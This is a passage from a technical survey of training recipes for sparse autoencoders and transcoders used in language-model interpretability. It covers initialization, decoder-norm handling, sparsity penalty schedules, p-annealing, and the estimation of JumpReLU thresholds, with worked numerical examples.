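| 40 | 20,395 | 37 | 11 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
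| 70 | 8,855 | 115 | 2 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.286 |

A further test with 15 seeds per method at k = 50 confirmed that the differences were not due to chance. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made every measure worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the directions in which the data varies. Any d_init from 256 to 2,048 worked, and the OpenMOSS guide's suggestion of about half of d is at the top of that range.

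On layer 7, the method still left 5,308 latents dead, compared with 98 under AuxK, but its reconstruction error was lower (0.289 against 0.298). Wang and colleagues suggest that the same d_init doesn't suit every layer, since layer 7 has a lower effective rank. With 1 million latents, the method alone again left more dead latents than AuxK but reconstructed better. Their headline result, a drop from 87% dead latents to under 1% at that size, also required switching the optimizer to SparseAdam.

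Restricting the initial weights to a subspace could make an SAE miss signals outside it. Wang and colleagues found almost the same error in the low-variance directions with this initialization (0.0033) as without it (0.0035). Blind raters found no significant difference in how consistent the activations of sampled latents were.

The method gave minimal gains on the residual stream, which is close to full rank. It also did little when training began with many active latents and reduced the number over time. Wang and colleagues saw this with JumpReLU under Conerly and colleagues' January 2025 recipe, and with a TopK schedule that lowers k during training. While many latents are active, their directions drift out of the subspace. For such schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend training on activations reduced by PCA until L0 reaches its target, then folding the projection into the weights and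 continuing in the full space.

Simon and colleagues found that genomic and protein activations with very low rank needed more aggressive settings than Wang and colleagues had tested. They consider the method's effectiveness on these activations less clear than whitening's.

### When the input and the target differ

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but predicts one set of activations from another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trains transcoders to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The argument for tied initialization does not hold for these transcoders. A latent that reads w from the input and writes w to the output reduces the error only if the MLP's output also has a positive component along w, which it may not, even when the input and output both have dimension d.

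The January 2025 recipe of Conerly and colleagues therefore doesn't tie the encoder to the decoder when input and target differ. It draws encoder entries uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n and keeps the decoder draw unchanged. The encoder scale is proportional to 1/√n instead of 1/n because the latents' contributions to the output point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their total grows only with √n. In a tied SAE, the contributions add up along x and their total grows in proportion to n. With biases at zero and equal input and output dimensions, the initial output is random noise with a norm about 0.24 times that of the input, at any n and d.

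*Cross-Layer TopK* also draws the encoder and decoder separately, but its encoder entries range from −1/√d to 1/√d. Its latents write to several later layers through separate decoders, whose entries range from −1/√(dL) to 1/√(dL), where L is the number of layers (36 for Qwen3-8B). A late layer receives contributions from up to L earlier ones, and the extra factor of 1/√L keeps the variance of their sum from growing with L.

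Other recipes start the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other where possible. *DifFRACT* (2026), which trains transcoders on a diffusion model, copies the decoder's transpose into the encoder. Its extra encoder weights for the diffusion time step start at zero, because any other start disrupted early training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses the transpose when the input and output dimensions are equal. When they differ, it builds an orthogonal basis from the encoder weights by QR decomposition, adds random vectors if the basis is too small, and takes the decoder from the result. This guarantees well-separated decoder directions but doesn't connect them to the original layer's output. None of these recipes comes with an ablation of the encoder and decoder initialization.

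Initialization may matter more for transcoders than for SAEs because many transcoder latents stay close to their initial weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for latents whose encoder and decoder both align with a single neuron of the original MLP. Only those latents reappeared consistently across random seeds, and the weights of the others stayed closer to their random starting values. About 30% of latents had a strong match in another seed when there were 32,000 latents, compared with about 2% when there were a million.

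A more principled start would set each latent's decoder direction by passing its encoder direction through the layer being imitated. If that layer were a linear map M, a latent with encoder direction w would get decoder direction Mw. The latents' contributions would then sum to a multiple of Mx, just as a tied SAE's sum to a multiple of x. Wang and colleagues do this for Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers, using the original attention head's weights. Combined with starting directions from each head's active subspace, this sharply reduced the number of dead units. They suggest the idea could extend to transcoders but leave that to future work. An MLP is not linear, so the right decoder direction would depend on the input, and a researcher would have to choose typical inputs at which to measure it.

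## Decoder norms and the sparsity penalty schedule

Researchers choose the initial length of the decoder columns, but gradient descent changes it, and under an L1 penalty the columns tend to grow. Unless the recipe prevents this, the penalty shrinks during training without making the SAE any sparser. Recipes also change the sparsity pressure deliberately during training, by raising λ from zero, lowering k or altering the penalty formula.

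### Lowering the penalty without becoming sparser

Take a latent with a value of 4 and a decoder column of length 1, and repeatedly halve its encoder row and bias while doubling its column:

| | Latent value | Column length | Size of contribution | L1 penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After one halving | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After ten halvings | 0.004 | 1,024 | 4 | 0.004 |

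The reconstruction and L0 are the same in every row. For any one latent, giving its decoder column length r has the same effect as dividing λ by r.

Gradient descent moves towards this solution on its own. The L1 penalty shrinks a latent's value z by λ/2, which leaves an error of λ/2 along the latent's decoder column. The column's gradient, −2z(x − x̂), has a component of −λz along the column, so the update lengthens the column slightly every time the latent fires.

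*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes how, without a correction, the latents of SAEs trained on a chess network can reach a low L1 norm but not a low L0. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't have this problem, since halving a latent's value doesn't change the count.

### Columns of length 1

Bricken and colleagues rescaled every decoder column to length 1 after each training step. This stops the autoencoder from lowering the sparsity penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening columns to compensate. But it interferes with Adam, which sets each weight's step size using the ratio of running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. The part of the gradient that lengthens the column enters both averages, even though the rescaling cancels the movement it causes. This part doesn't average out over time, because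 it points the same way whenever the latent fires.

The remedy is to remove that part before Adam uses the gradient. For a column w of length 1 with gradient g, the update is

```
g ← g − (g·w) w
```

Suppose a decoder column is w = (0.6, 0.8), and gradient descent would move it 5 units along w and 1 unit along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), for a total step of (3.8, 3.4). When gradients are steady, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size, so its step is the learning rate times (1, 1). The component along the perpendicular direction, which turns the column, is only 0.2 times the learning rate. Removing the parallel part of the gradient first changes the gradient descent step to (0.8, −0.6) and Adam's step to the learning rate times (1, −1). The perpendicular component is then 1.4 times the learning rate, so the column turns seven times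 as fast. Adam's step still has a small component along w, which is why recipes that remove the parallel gradient also rescale the columns.

Bricken and colleagues report a "small but real reduction in total loss" from this method but give no figure. Gao and colleagues adopted it, and Stevens's guide includes short PyTorch code for both operations. Recent recipes still use them, including those in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), which trains TopK SAEs.

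*ScopeSAE* (2026) rescales the decoder columns only every 10 steps. At its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, Adam can move each weight by about 0.005 over those 10 steps. The length of a 2,048-weight column could therefore change by up to about a fifth between rescalings, if every step moved the weights in the same direction. This change is small compared with unconstrained growth, but *ScopeSAE* doesn't compare its schedule with rescaling at every step.

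### Multiplying the penalty by the column's length

In April 2024 Conerly and colleagues dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead. With w_i for decoder column i, their loss is

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i ‖w_i‖
```

Halving z_i and doubling w_i now leaves the penalty unchanged. Conerly and colleagues believed the new penalty was their most important change to Bricken and colleagues' recipe. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this penalty RI-L1, for reparameterisation-invariant L1.

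The columns finish training with different lengths, so the latent values aren't directly comparable with those of an SAE that has columns of length 1. Conerly and colleagues fix this with a rescaling after training:

```
row i of W_enc  →  ‖w_i‖ · (row i of W_enc)
b_enc,i         →  ‖w_i‖ · b_enc,i
w_i             →  w_i / ‖w_i‖
```

When a decoder column of length 0.25 is rescaled to length 1, a latent value of 8 becomes 2. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction has length 2 in both cases. In a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold needs the same scaling as the latent's value, or some latents will fire on different tokens. The formulas in the January 2025 note by Conerly and colleagues leave out the threshold, so anyone using them for a JumpReLU SAE has to add it.

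In this example, the norm-weighted penalty is 8 × 0.25 = 2, the same as the ordinary L1 penalty after rescaling. Any ReLU SAE trained with the new loss can be rescaled in this way to have unit-norm decoder columns without changing its reconstructions or loss. The two methods therefore have the same best solutions up to rescaling, and any difference between them comes from how training reaches those solutions.

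Conerly and colleagues don't say why their version trains better. One possible reason is that short columns turn faster, because the length of an Adam step doesn't depend on the length of the column. At their default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and d = 4,096, a step is at most about 0.003 long. A step of that length can turn a column of length 1 by 0.2 degrees and a column of length 0.1, their usual starting length, by almost 2 degrees. Faster turning could help latents find useful directions sooner.

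The evidence for the change is indirect, because the new penalty was only one of several changes. With large numbers of latents, the older setup often had higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones, while the new setup scaled to several million latents without these problems. Conerly and colleagues judged changes by the total loss and were generally interested in any that consistently lowered it by 1% or more. They were wary of comparing runs by L0 because it can be unstable. In one case, training for twice as long with half the latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by under 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

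Results from other labs fit their account but don't isolate the cause. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, with both the ordinary L1 penalty and the RI-L1 penalty. They say the L1 version needs resampling, the periodic re-initialization of dead latents, to train effectively, but don't say this about the RI-L1 version. In their ReLU baselines on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used the norm-weighted penalty and a gradual increase in λ instead of resampling. They counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired for 10 million tokens, and these baselines generally had few dead latents, about as many as their TopK SAEs or fewer. Their GPT-2 baselines, which kept unit-norm decoder columns and resampling, also had few dead latents.

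### Column length in TopK SAEs

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty that training could lower by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder columns, so Gao and colleagues call normalizing the columns optional. They found that rescaling the columns to length 1 slightly lowered the error in their GPT-2 small ablation, and they used it in all their experiments.

Column length also affects which latents a TopK SAE should keep, but the SAE ranks them by pre-activation alone. Suppose one latent has a pre-activation of 2 and a column of length 1, and another has a pre-activation of 1 and a column of length 3. The second would add more to the reconstruction, but at k = 1 the SAE keeps the first. Rescaling the columns after training would reverse the ranking and change the output. *Llama Scope* avoids both problems by ranking latents by the product of pre-activation and column length. Its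 columns can therefore have any length during training, and rescaling them afterwards doesn't change the output.

*Llama Scope* also tests this ranking against unit columns. The SAE with unit columns explained at least 0.05 less of the variance, a large gap that the paper says is probably due to a bug in its copy of the baseline. Its other argument, that removing the parallel gradient adds noise to Adam's averages, is a conjecture. The gap doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose ablation turned off normalization but kept the ordinary ranking.

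### Why λ starts at zero

Most recipes that use an L1 penalty start with λ = 0 and raise it in a straight line. At full strength, the penalty would silence latents before they had learned anything useful. The gradient of the loss with respect to the value of a latent with a unit column w is

```
λ − 2 w·(x − x̂)
```

A positive gradient lowers the latent's value, so the latent grows on a token only if the dot product of its direction with the remaining error, w·(x − x̂), exceeds λ/2.

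The April 2024 recipe scales activations to length √d and uses λ = 5 by default. Early in training, the error is still about as large as x, and for a random direction w, the product w·x has a standard deviation of about 1. Firing reduces the loss only when this product exceeds λ/2 = 2.5. Only about 1% of the tokens on which a randomly oriented latent fires meet this threshold, so the penalty pushes its activation down on the other 99% until it stops firing. A latent that already points along a real concept is much less likely to die. If an activation with d = 4,096 consists of 40 equally strong concepts in nearly orthogonal directions, each has a strength of about 10, four times the threshold.

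In that recipe λ rises from 0 to 5 over the first 5% of steps, or 10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000. For a latent that still has a random direction, the same calculation gives:

| Step | λ | Share of its firings on which the latent grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1% |

The average push on the latent when it fires turns negative once λ passes about 1.6, at around step 3,200. The latent has until roughly then to learn a useful direction. Real training is more complicated, because the error shrinks as other latents learn and the starting reconstruction vector may already be too long.

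Anthropic's interpretability team had seen such latents earlier. In the February 2024 note on latents that fire extremely rarely, Templeton, Batson and Henighan suggested that these latents had never found a useful decoder direction and received negative gradients whenever they fired. They attributed this to the L1 penalty killing latents too early, which they called "a constant struggle" in SAE training. The idea of introducing a sparsity penalty gradually is older than SAEs for language models. *Occam's Gates* (2015), which penalizes open gates in a neural network, warns that imposing sparsity too soon can lead to a poor solution in which every gate is closed. It raises its penalty linearly or quadratically over the training epochs.

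### How long the ramp should last

Published recipes vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 steps for the SAEs in *SAEBench*, about 2% of a run of 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048.

| Recipe | How λ rises |
|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, *SAEBench* | First 5,000 steps, about 2% of the run |
| Conerly and colleagues, April 2024 | First 5% of steps |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 baselines | First 5% of steps |
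| *SynthSAEBench*, L1 SAEs | First third of the run, then automatic adjustment |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | Whole run |
| Conerly and colleagues, January 2025 | Whole run |

None of these recipes comes with an ablation of the ramp's length. Anthropic lengthened the ramp from 5% of the run to the full run, but changed the activation function, penalty and initialization at the same time, so the change provides little evidence about the effect of ramp length.

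When λ ramps up over the whole run, a checkpoint from the middle of training has been trained with at most half the final λ, so its L0 is a poor guide to the finished SAE's. In the January 2025 recipe, the learning rate also falls to zero over the last 20% of steps, while λ climbs from 80% to 100% of its final value. The SAE may not fully adapt to these last increases, which would leave its L0 somewhat higher than in a longer run with the same final λ.

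A ramp with a fixed number of steps also takes up a larger share of a short run than a long one, which is a problem when researchers compare runs of different lengths. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a 5,000-step ramp and a batch size of 2,048 and compares budgets from 5 million to 500 million activations. If training used each activation once, the ramp would take up 2% of the longest run and 20% of a run on 50 million activations. A run on 5 million would end after about 2,400 steps, with λ at about half its final value. Setting the ramp length as a fraction of the run avoids this problem.

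*SynthSAEBench* replaces the fixed schedule with a tuner that adjusts λ during training to reach a target L0. Its L1 SAEs ramp λ up over the first third of the run, and then the tuner starts. Its JumpReLU SAEs skip the ramp, start at a coefficient of 1.0 and use the tuner from the first step, and the paper reports few dead latents. So the ramp isn't always necessary, although these SAEs were trained on synthetic activations with settings chosen to work well on them.

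### Lowering k during training

TopK SAEs have no λ to raise, but they can start with a large k and lower it. *Llama Scope* lowers k from 4,096, the activation dimension d, to 50 over the first 10% of steps. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, the share that can learn from a given token falls from one in eight to one in 655.

With a linear schedule from a high starting point, the SAE spends most of the ramp far from its final sparsity. Halfway through, k is still 2,073, and it falls below 500 only in the last ninth of the ramp. The largest relative drops come at the end, so the SAE has little time to adjust to them. Lowering k by a constant percentage at each step would make the relative drops equal, but *Llama Scope* doesn't test this.

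The paper compares its schedule with a constant k on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. With the schedule, almost every latent fired at least once per million tokens throughout training. With k fixed at 50, the latents didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through. Both SAEs reached the same final squared error, but the one with the schedule reached it sooner. The comparison covers only one layer and one SAE size. *Llama Scope* also trains without an auxiliary loss for dead latents, which it reports are rarely a problem in its SAEs. Its target was for about 10% of latents not to fire in 100,000 tokens, a window 100 times shorter than the usual 10 million.

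EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers a linear decay schedule for k in its open-source library sparsify. The library's developers have said informally that the schedule fixed dead latents, as did changing the optimizer, but they gave no figures.

*SoftSAE* (2026) tests a related schedule. It replaces the hard cut-off of TopK with a smooth one, so that the number of active latents can vary with the input. During training, it sharpens the cut-off and lowers the target k. In an ablation on activations from CLIP, a vision-language model, removing both schedules together slightly worsened reconstruction. The paper describes the gains as modest but consistent across settings. The ablation doesn't show how much of the gain came from lowering k.

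Recent recipes use k schedules of very different lengths. The TopK variants in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reach their final k after 1% of training, compared with 10% in *Llama Scope*. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* tightens its TopK threshold over the course of training.

### p-annealing

Raising λ changes how strong the penalty is but not how it treats weak and strong activations. L1 pushes every active latent down equally hard, which is why it causes shrinkage. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, instead change the formula during the run. Their penalty is

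```
S(z) = Σ z_i^p
```

At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 it approaches a count of the active latents. Lower values of p push hardest on weak activations:

| Latent value z | Penalty, p = 1 | Penalty, p = 0.2 | Gradient, p = 1 | Gradient, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.03 |

At p = 0.2 a weak activation gets a strong push towards zero, and a strong one is left almost alone.

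Training with a low p from the start doesn't work well. The penalty is then non-convex, and early experiments got stuck in poor local optima. The schedule therefore has three parts:

1. Train with p = 1 for the first 10,000 steps.
2. Lower p in a straight line until it reaches 0.2 at the end of the run.
3. Each time p changes, adjust λ so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same:

```
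λ_new = λ_old · ( Σ z^p_old ) / ( Σ z^p_new )
```

The sums run over all latents and over the last few batches. Without this correction, the strength of the penalty would change as p falls. If active latents typically have a value of 0.1, z^p rises from 0.1 to 0.63 as p falls from 1 to 0.2, so a λ suited to the end of training would be about six times too weak at the start. When the researchers kept λ constant, the results were worse than with a constant p.

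Shrinkage depends on p even when the total penalty is held fixed. If every latent value in the SAE grows by 1%, an Lp penalty grows by about p%. At p = 0.2, the pressure to scale all the values down together is therefore a fifth of what it is under L1 for the same total penalty.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where they could check whether latents matched known facts about the board, such as a knight standing on f3. To score coverage, they found the latent that best identified each fact and averaged the F1 scores across facts. Each run used 300 million tokens, or about 37,000 steps, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

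SAEs with p-annealing consistently beat those with a constant L1 penalty on L0, loss recovered and coverage. They had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more compute per forward pass, although the Gated SAEs sometimes recovered more of the loss. The two methods also reduced shrinkage by similar amounts. The best coverage by any SAE was 0.48 on chess and 0.52 on Othello, far below the 0.98 and 0.99 reached by linear probes, which are classifiers trained with labels.

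Later results on an ordinary language model showed that p-annealing can leave many latents dead. *Aligned Training* (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and with p-annealing alone, only about 73% of latents stayed alive. Adding the paper's own training method, which has no extra parameters to tune, brought the dead share close to zero at every sparsity level and raised explained variance at most of them. P-annealing alone had slightly higher loss recovered at the sparsest settings. Latents may die because the penalty pushes harder on a latent as its value falls, as the gradient table shows, so a latent that fires only weakly quickly stops firing.

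### The tanh penalty

A few months before the p-annealing paper, Anthropic researchers had tried a fixed penalty that also spares strong activations. In a February 2024 note, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues write that they had come to see shrinkage as one reason why their SAEs recovered less of the MLP layer's contribution than they had hoped. They replaced the L1 term for each latent with

```
(A/B) · tanh(B z)
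```

This penalty has a slope of about A when a latent barely fires, like an L1 penalty with λ = A. For large z, it levels off at A/B. With A = 5 and B = 1, the slope is 4.95 at z = 0.1 but only 0.05 at z = 3, so the penalty barely shrinks strongly active latents.

SAEs trained this way did better on L0 and loss recovered together, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a large number of latents that fired very often. Some fired on more than 10% of tokens, far more often than any latent under the L1 penalty. Varying both A and B over a wide range didn't fix the problem, and neither did several small changes to the architecture.

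One explanation was that L1 prevents dense latents because it also penalizes strong activations. In its simplest form, this explanation says that a latent activates rarely only if the penalty on it is strong enough. A large enough tanh penalty should then also have eliminated the dense latents, but it didn't. The researchers had no better theory and set the approach aside, though they still thought that solving shrinkage would be important.

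The episode is a reason for caution about results that rest only on L0 and loss recovered, including some of those for p-annealing. A low p also penalizes strong activations only lightly, and Karvonen and colleagues don't report how often individual latents fired. Their coverage scores are somewhat reassuring, since a latent that fires on every input would identify few facts about the board. Anthropic returned to the tanh penalty in January 2025, with decoder norms inside the tanh and JumpReLU in place of ReLU.

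## Training JumpReLU thresholds

Google's Gemma Scope SAEs and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe both use JumpReLU, so training has to find a good threshold θ for each latent. Ordinary backpropagation can't do this.

Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 0.15 on some token and a threshold θ of 0.10. Raising θ to 0.11 or 0.14 doesn't change the loss, because the latent still fires with a value of 0.15. When θ passes 0.15, the latent stops firing and the loss jumps. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is therefore zero everywhere except at θ = 0.15, where it doesn't exist.

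The average loss over many tokens is smoother. A small rise in θ silences the latent on the few tokens whose pre-activations were just above it, so the average changes a little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced JumpReLU SAEs in July 2024, derived the slope of this average:

```
dE[L]/dθ = (saving − λ) · p(θ)
```

Here p(θ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. The saving is the average amount by which firing reduces the squared error on those borderline tokens. Let r be the error that the other latents leave, and let the decoder column w have length 1. A latent with value θ changes the squared error from ‖r‖² to ‖r − θw‖², so

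```
saving = 2θ (w·r) − θ²
```

Gradient descent lowers a latent's threshold θ when activations just above it reduce the squared reconstruction error by more than the sparsity penalty λ, and raises it when they reduce the error by less. If the latent's value at the threshold matches what the reconstruction is missing along its decoder direction w, so that w·r = θ, where r is the residual without that latent, then activating it reduces the error by θ² and the threshold settles near √λ.

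### The straight-through estimator

Almost no token lands exactly on the threshold, so a batch can't measure this slope directly. The method uses the tokens that land close to it. During backpropagation, it replaces the true derivatives with artificial ones:

```
derivative of the latent's value:         −θ/ε   if |z_pre − θ| < ε/2, otherwise 0
derivative of "the latent is active":     −1/ε   if |z_pre − θ| < ε/2, otherwise 0
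```

The number ε is the width of a window centred on θ. Putting the two derivatives into the loss gives each token's contribution to the threshold's gradient:

```
(2θ w·(x − x̂) − λ) / ε    inside the window
0                          outside the window
```

This is a standard way to estimate a density from samples by counting those in a narrow bin and dividing by the bin's width.

Suppose θ = 0.10, ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, so the window runs from 0.09 to 0.11.

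| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| Inside the window? | Yes | No |
| Latent's value | 0 | 0.15 |
| Remaining error along w | 0.09 | any |
| Contribution to the gradient of θ | (2 × 0.10 × 0.09 − 0.005) / 0.02 = 0.65 | 0 |

The positive gradient lowers θ, which brings the latent closer to firing on token A. Token B does not affect the threshold but still trains the encoder and decoder as usual.

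The estimator overstates the saving from firing on token A, using 0.018 when the real saving would be 0.008. This is because the latent is inactive, so the error does not yet include its output. The estimator understates the saving for a token just above the threshold. If that token's pre-activation is 0.105 and the other latents leave the same error of 0.09, the remaining error along w is −0.015 and the token contributes −0.4. Averaging this with token A's 0.65 gives 0.125, close to the 0.15 that the real saving would give. The estimator therefore depends on averaging over tokens on both sides of the threshold.

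### The original recipe

In the recipe of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, only the thresholds receive a gradient from the penalty on the number of active latents, so the encoder, decoder and biases train purely for reconstruction, much as they do in a TopK SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001 and set ε to 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. They train the logarithm of each threshold to keep the threshold positive.

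In a comparison on Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents, even without resampling or an extra loss term. A latent counted as dead if it fired on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. Five people rated 405 latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs and found the three types about equally interpretable.

Replacing the flat window with a triangular, Gaussian or Epanechnikov (parabolic) one hardly changed the results of SAEs trained on 2 billion tokens.

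The width of the window matters much more. Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide window gives steady but biased gradients, so the SAEs become sparse but reconstruct worse than they could. A window that is too narrow makes the gradients so noisy that the thresholds fail to train, and the SAE never becomes sparse. The team chose a width of 0.001 after sweeps over several layers and sites.

Even that width catches very few tokens. In *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, a forum thread about the method, one of its developers wrote that with a batch of 4,096 hardly any activations fall in the window, even for the most frequent latents. A rough calculation agrees. In Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584, so an encoder row of length 1 gives pre-activations with a standard deviation of about 0.017 on activations of length 1. If the pre-activations are normal and centred on zero, an SAE with 131,072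 latents has:

| Threshold θ | Latents firing per token | Tokens in the window, per latent and batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 62,000 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 180 | 1.1 |
| 0.067 | 4 | 0.03 |

Trained latents have heavier tails than this, so the exact numbers will differ. The developers tried larger batches and momentum to reduce the noise, but neither helped much when trained on the same number of tokens. They also suspected that a single ε is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, but they had no reliable way to adapt it to each latent during training.

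The first row also shows why this recipe starts slowly. At first, nearly half of all latents fire on each token. Adam changes the logarithm of θ by only about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per step, so raising θ from 0.001 to 0.05 would take about 56,000 steps, or 230 million tokens, even if every step raised it. Steps with no token in the window slow the increase further.

One researcher who used this method reported informally that L0 barely fell, and changing λ seemed to have no effect, until more than a billion tokens into training. This is a serious obstacle for anyone with a small budget. It mattered less to Google, where Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

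### Why the scale of the activations matters

The threshold and the window are both measured in units of the pre-activations. If a researcher multiplies every activation by c and leaves the settings alone, three things change:

- The window catches only about 1/c as many tokens.
- The starting threshold is c times lower relative to the data.
- λ acts like λ/c², as it does for any penalty on the number of active latents.

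If the activations aren't rescaled, an ε that works at one layer can stop the thresholds from training at another. Partly for this reason, Lieberum and colleagues rescale the activations, and then use the same ε for every SAE they release.

Anyone copying ε from another recipe needs to convert it. What counts is how large a contribution to the reconstruction the window spans, as a share of the activation's length. For a decoder column that isn't of length 1, this means multiplying ε by the column's length and dividing by the activation's:

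| Recipe | Activation length | Starting column length | ε | ε as a share of activation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Conerly and colleagues, January 2025, at d = 4,096 | 64 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.018 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 28 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.018 |

By this measure, the last two windows are equally wide, though they look very different, and both are about 18 times as wide as the first. The column lengths change during training, so the comparison holds only at the start of a run.

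### Aiming at a chosen L0

The same estimator works for other penalties that depend on which latents fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance from a target:

```
λ (L0 / L0_target − 1)²
```

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended up close to their target sparsity and reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty. With this method, there is no need to search for a λ that gives the desired sparsity.

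McDougall and colleagues adopted a version of this penalty for Gemma Scope 2, λ(2/L0_target)(L0 − L0_target)², and kept the original threshold and window of 0.001. They chose the factor 2/L0_target so that the pressure on L0 would roughly match that of the ordinary penalty at twice the target. But the formula gives four times the ordinary pressure there, and the pressures are equal at 1.25 times the target. A λ tuned for one penalty may therefore need adjusting for the other.

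They also added a second penalty on latents that fire very often. A latent's firing frequency is the average of its on-or-off value over a batch, so the estimator can train thresholds to reduce it. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this penalty prevented high-frequency latents from forming. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had expected that a change to the loss could do this, but warned that it might reduce JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage over Gated SAEs. Neither Gemma Scope 2 document compares results with and without the penalty.

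### Anthropic's January 2025 version

Conerly and colleagues kept the estimator and changed most of what surrounds it. Their loss is

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4 z_i ‖w_i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − z_pre,i) ‖w_i‖
```

where w_i is the latent's decoder column. The last term is the pre-activation loss.

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | Conerly and colleagues, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scale | Mean squared length 1 | Mean length √d |
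| Sparsity penalty | Number of active latents | tanh, with c = 4 |
| What the penalty trains | Thresholds | All parameters |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | "0.1" (see below) |
| Window width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Loss on silent latents | None | Coefficient 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Usual λ | Varies with the desired L0 | About 10 to 20 |

With c = 4, the tanh penalty is 0.38λ for a latent that contributes 0.1 to the reconstruction, 0.96λ for one that contributes 0.5, and 0.999λ for one that contributes 1. On activations of length √d, most useful contributions are larger than 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active latents. Unlike a count, it has a slope for weak activations, about 3.4λ at a contribution of 0.1. The resulting gradient pushes the latent's value down by changing its encoder row and bias. In the original recipe, the penalty can turn off a weak latent only by raising its threshold.

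The penalty's gradient reaches the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds, because the penalty depends on both the latent's value and its decoder column. This gives the optimizer more ways to make the SAE sparse, but the gradient no longer exactly matches the slope of the average loss. Averaging the slopes just below and just above the threshold gives the right size for the jump in squared error, but not for the jump in a tanh penalty, because tanh levels off. With a decoder column of length 1 and a threshold of 1.1, firing adds about λ to the loss, while the estimator's gradient corresponds to a jump of about 2.2λ. Conerly and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, and the method evidently works despite it.

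**The starting threshold.** The note's 0.1 may be θ or log θ; if it is log θ, θ is about 1.1. Either way, the calibrated encoder bias makes about 10,000 latents fire on each token at the start of training, and the short encoder rows keep every pre-activation close to its threshold. With d = 4,096 and 131,072 latents, a typical pre-activation varies by about 0.02 across tokens, while the window extends 1 on either side of θ. Every threshold therefore gets a gradient from practically every token, compared with about 2% of tokens at the start of the original recipe.

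### Starting too low or too high

Both recipes begin with far more active latents than the finished SAE should have, which is safer than beginning with too few. If a latent's threshold starts far above its pre-activations, the latent never fires and no pre-activation falls in the window around the threshold. Without a pre-activation loss, neither its threshold nor its weights then get any gradient. A latent whose threshold starts too low fires often and gets plenty of gradient.

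A toy experiment suggests that starting too sparse harms even the latents that survive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built synthetic activations from 50 known directions, with 11 active at a time on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs that moved to the correct L0 of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for 5,000 more. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct directions, while one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones.

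Their explanation is that a very sparse SAE reconstructs activations better when its latents mix concepts. If two concepts often occur together and only one latent may fire, a latent that points partly along both reconstructs the activation better than one that points along the first alone. They show that when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct solution isn't a local minimum of the squared error. Latents that have learned such mixtures don't easily separate into single concepts when L0 rises. The experiment used BatchTopK, so it supports low starting thresholds in JumpReLU SAEs only by analogy.

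### The pre-activation loss

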